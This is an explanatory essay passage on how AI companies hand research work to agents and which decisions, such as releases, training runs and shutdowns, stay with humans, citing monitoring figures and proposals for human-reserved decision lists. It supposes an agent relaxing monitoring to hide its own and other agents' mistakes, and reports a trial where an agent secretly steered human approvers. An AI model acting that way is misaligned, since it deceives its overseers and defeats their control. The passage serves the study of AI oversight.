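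AI companies make the decisions that matter most for this kind of control, and some have set limits for their customers. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) reports that Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its products for fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involvement. It also reports that in January the Pentagon had apparently dropped its own requirement that operators be able to exercise appropriate judgement. Anthropic's limit still allowed Claude to rank targets in Iran, because people approved the strikes.

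Companies reveal much less about the decisions they reserve for their own staff. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety testing group Apollo Research, examines how far AI developers have passed their research to AI agents. It finds that senior people still approve the most consequential steps, such as releasing a model, but that it is unclear which decisions companies have committed to keep in human hands however capable the agents become. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval of "certain decisions" but has not named them.

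The work around those decisions is quickly being automated. By August 2026, agents led 26% of Anthropic's research and development work, up from less than 1% in February. An agent led a task if it completed most of it from a general request while people supervised. Anthropic's automatic monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' activity a week, and people read about 50 of them. The company reports that its agents spend around 80% of their sessions waiting for a human. A firm in a race has a strong reason to remove that wait to save time, but the race itself created the shortage of time.

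Some of these decisions can look routine, such as choosing how closely to monitor a group of agents, which resembles setting a warning threshold at a depot. Pistillo and colleagues note that an existing classification of AI research tasks includes deciding which experiment to run next and what to ship, but not whether to relax monitoring. An agent that made that decision badly could hide its own later mistakes and those of every agent it worked with. By contrast, companies would probably never think of handing over the naming of a new model, though hardly anyone would be harmed if they did.

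Pistillo and colleagues want companies to publish a list of decisions reserved for humans, which might include large training runs, releases and shutdowns. They would also have companies report every case in which an agent made one of those decisions anyway, and test the people who give approval by slipping flawed proposals among the real ones. They suggest the test because of a trial in which people chose, 86% of the time, the option their AI agent had secretly been told to favour. A company could therefore require human approval for every decision on its list and still have its agents determine most of the outcomes.
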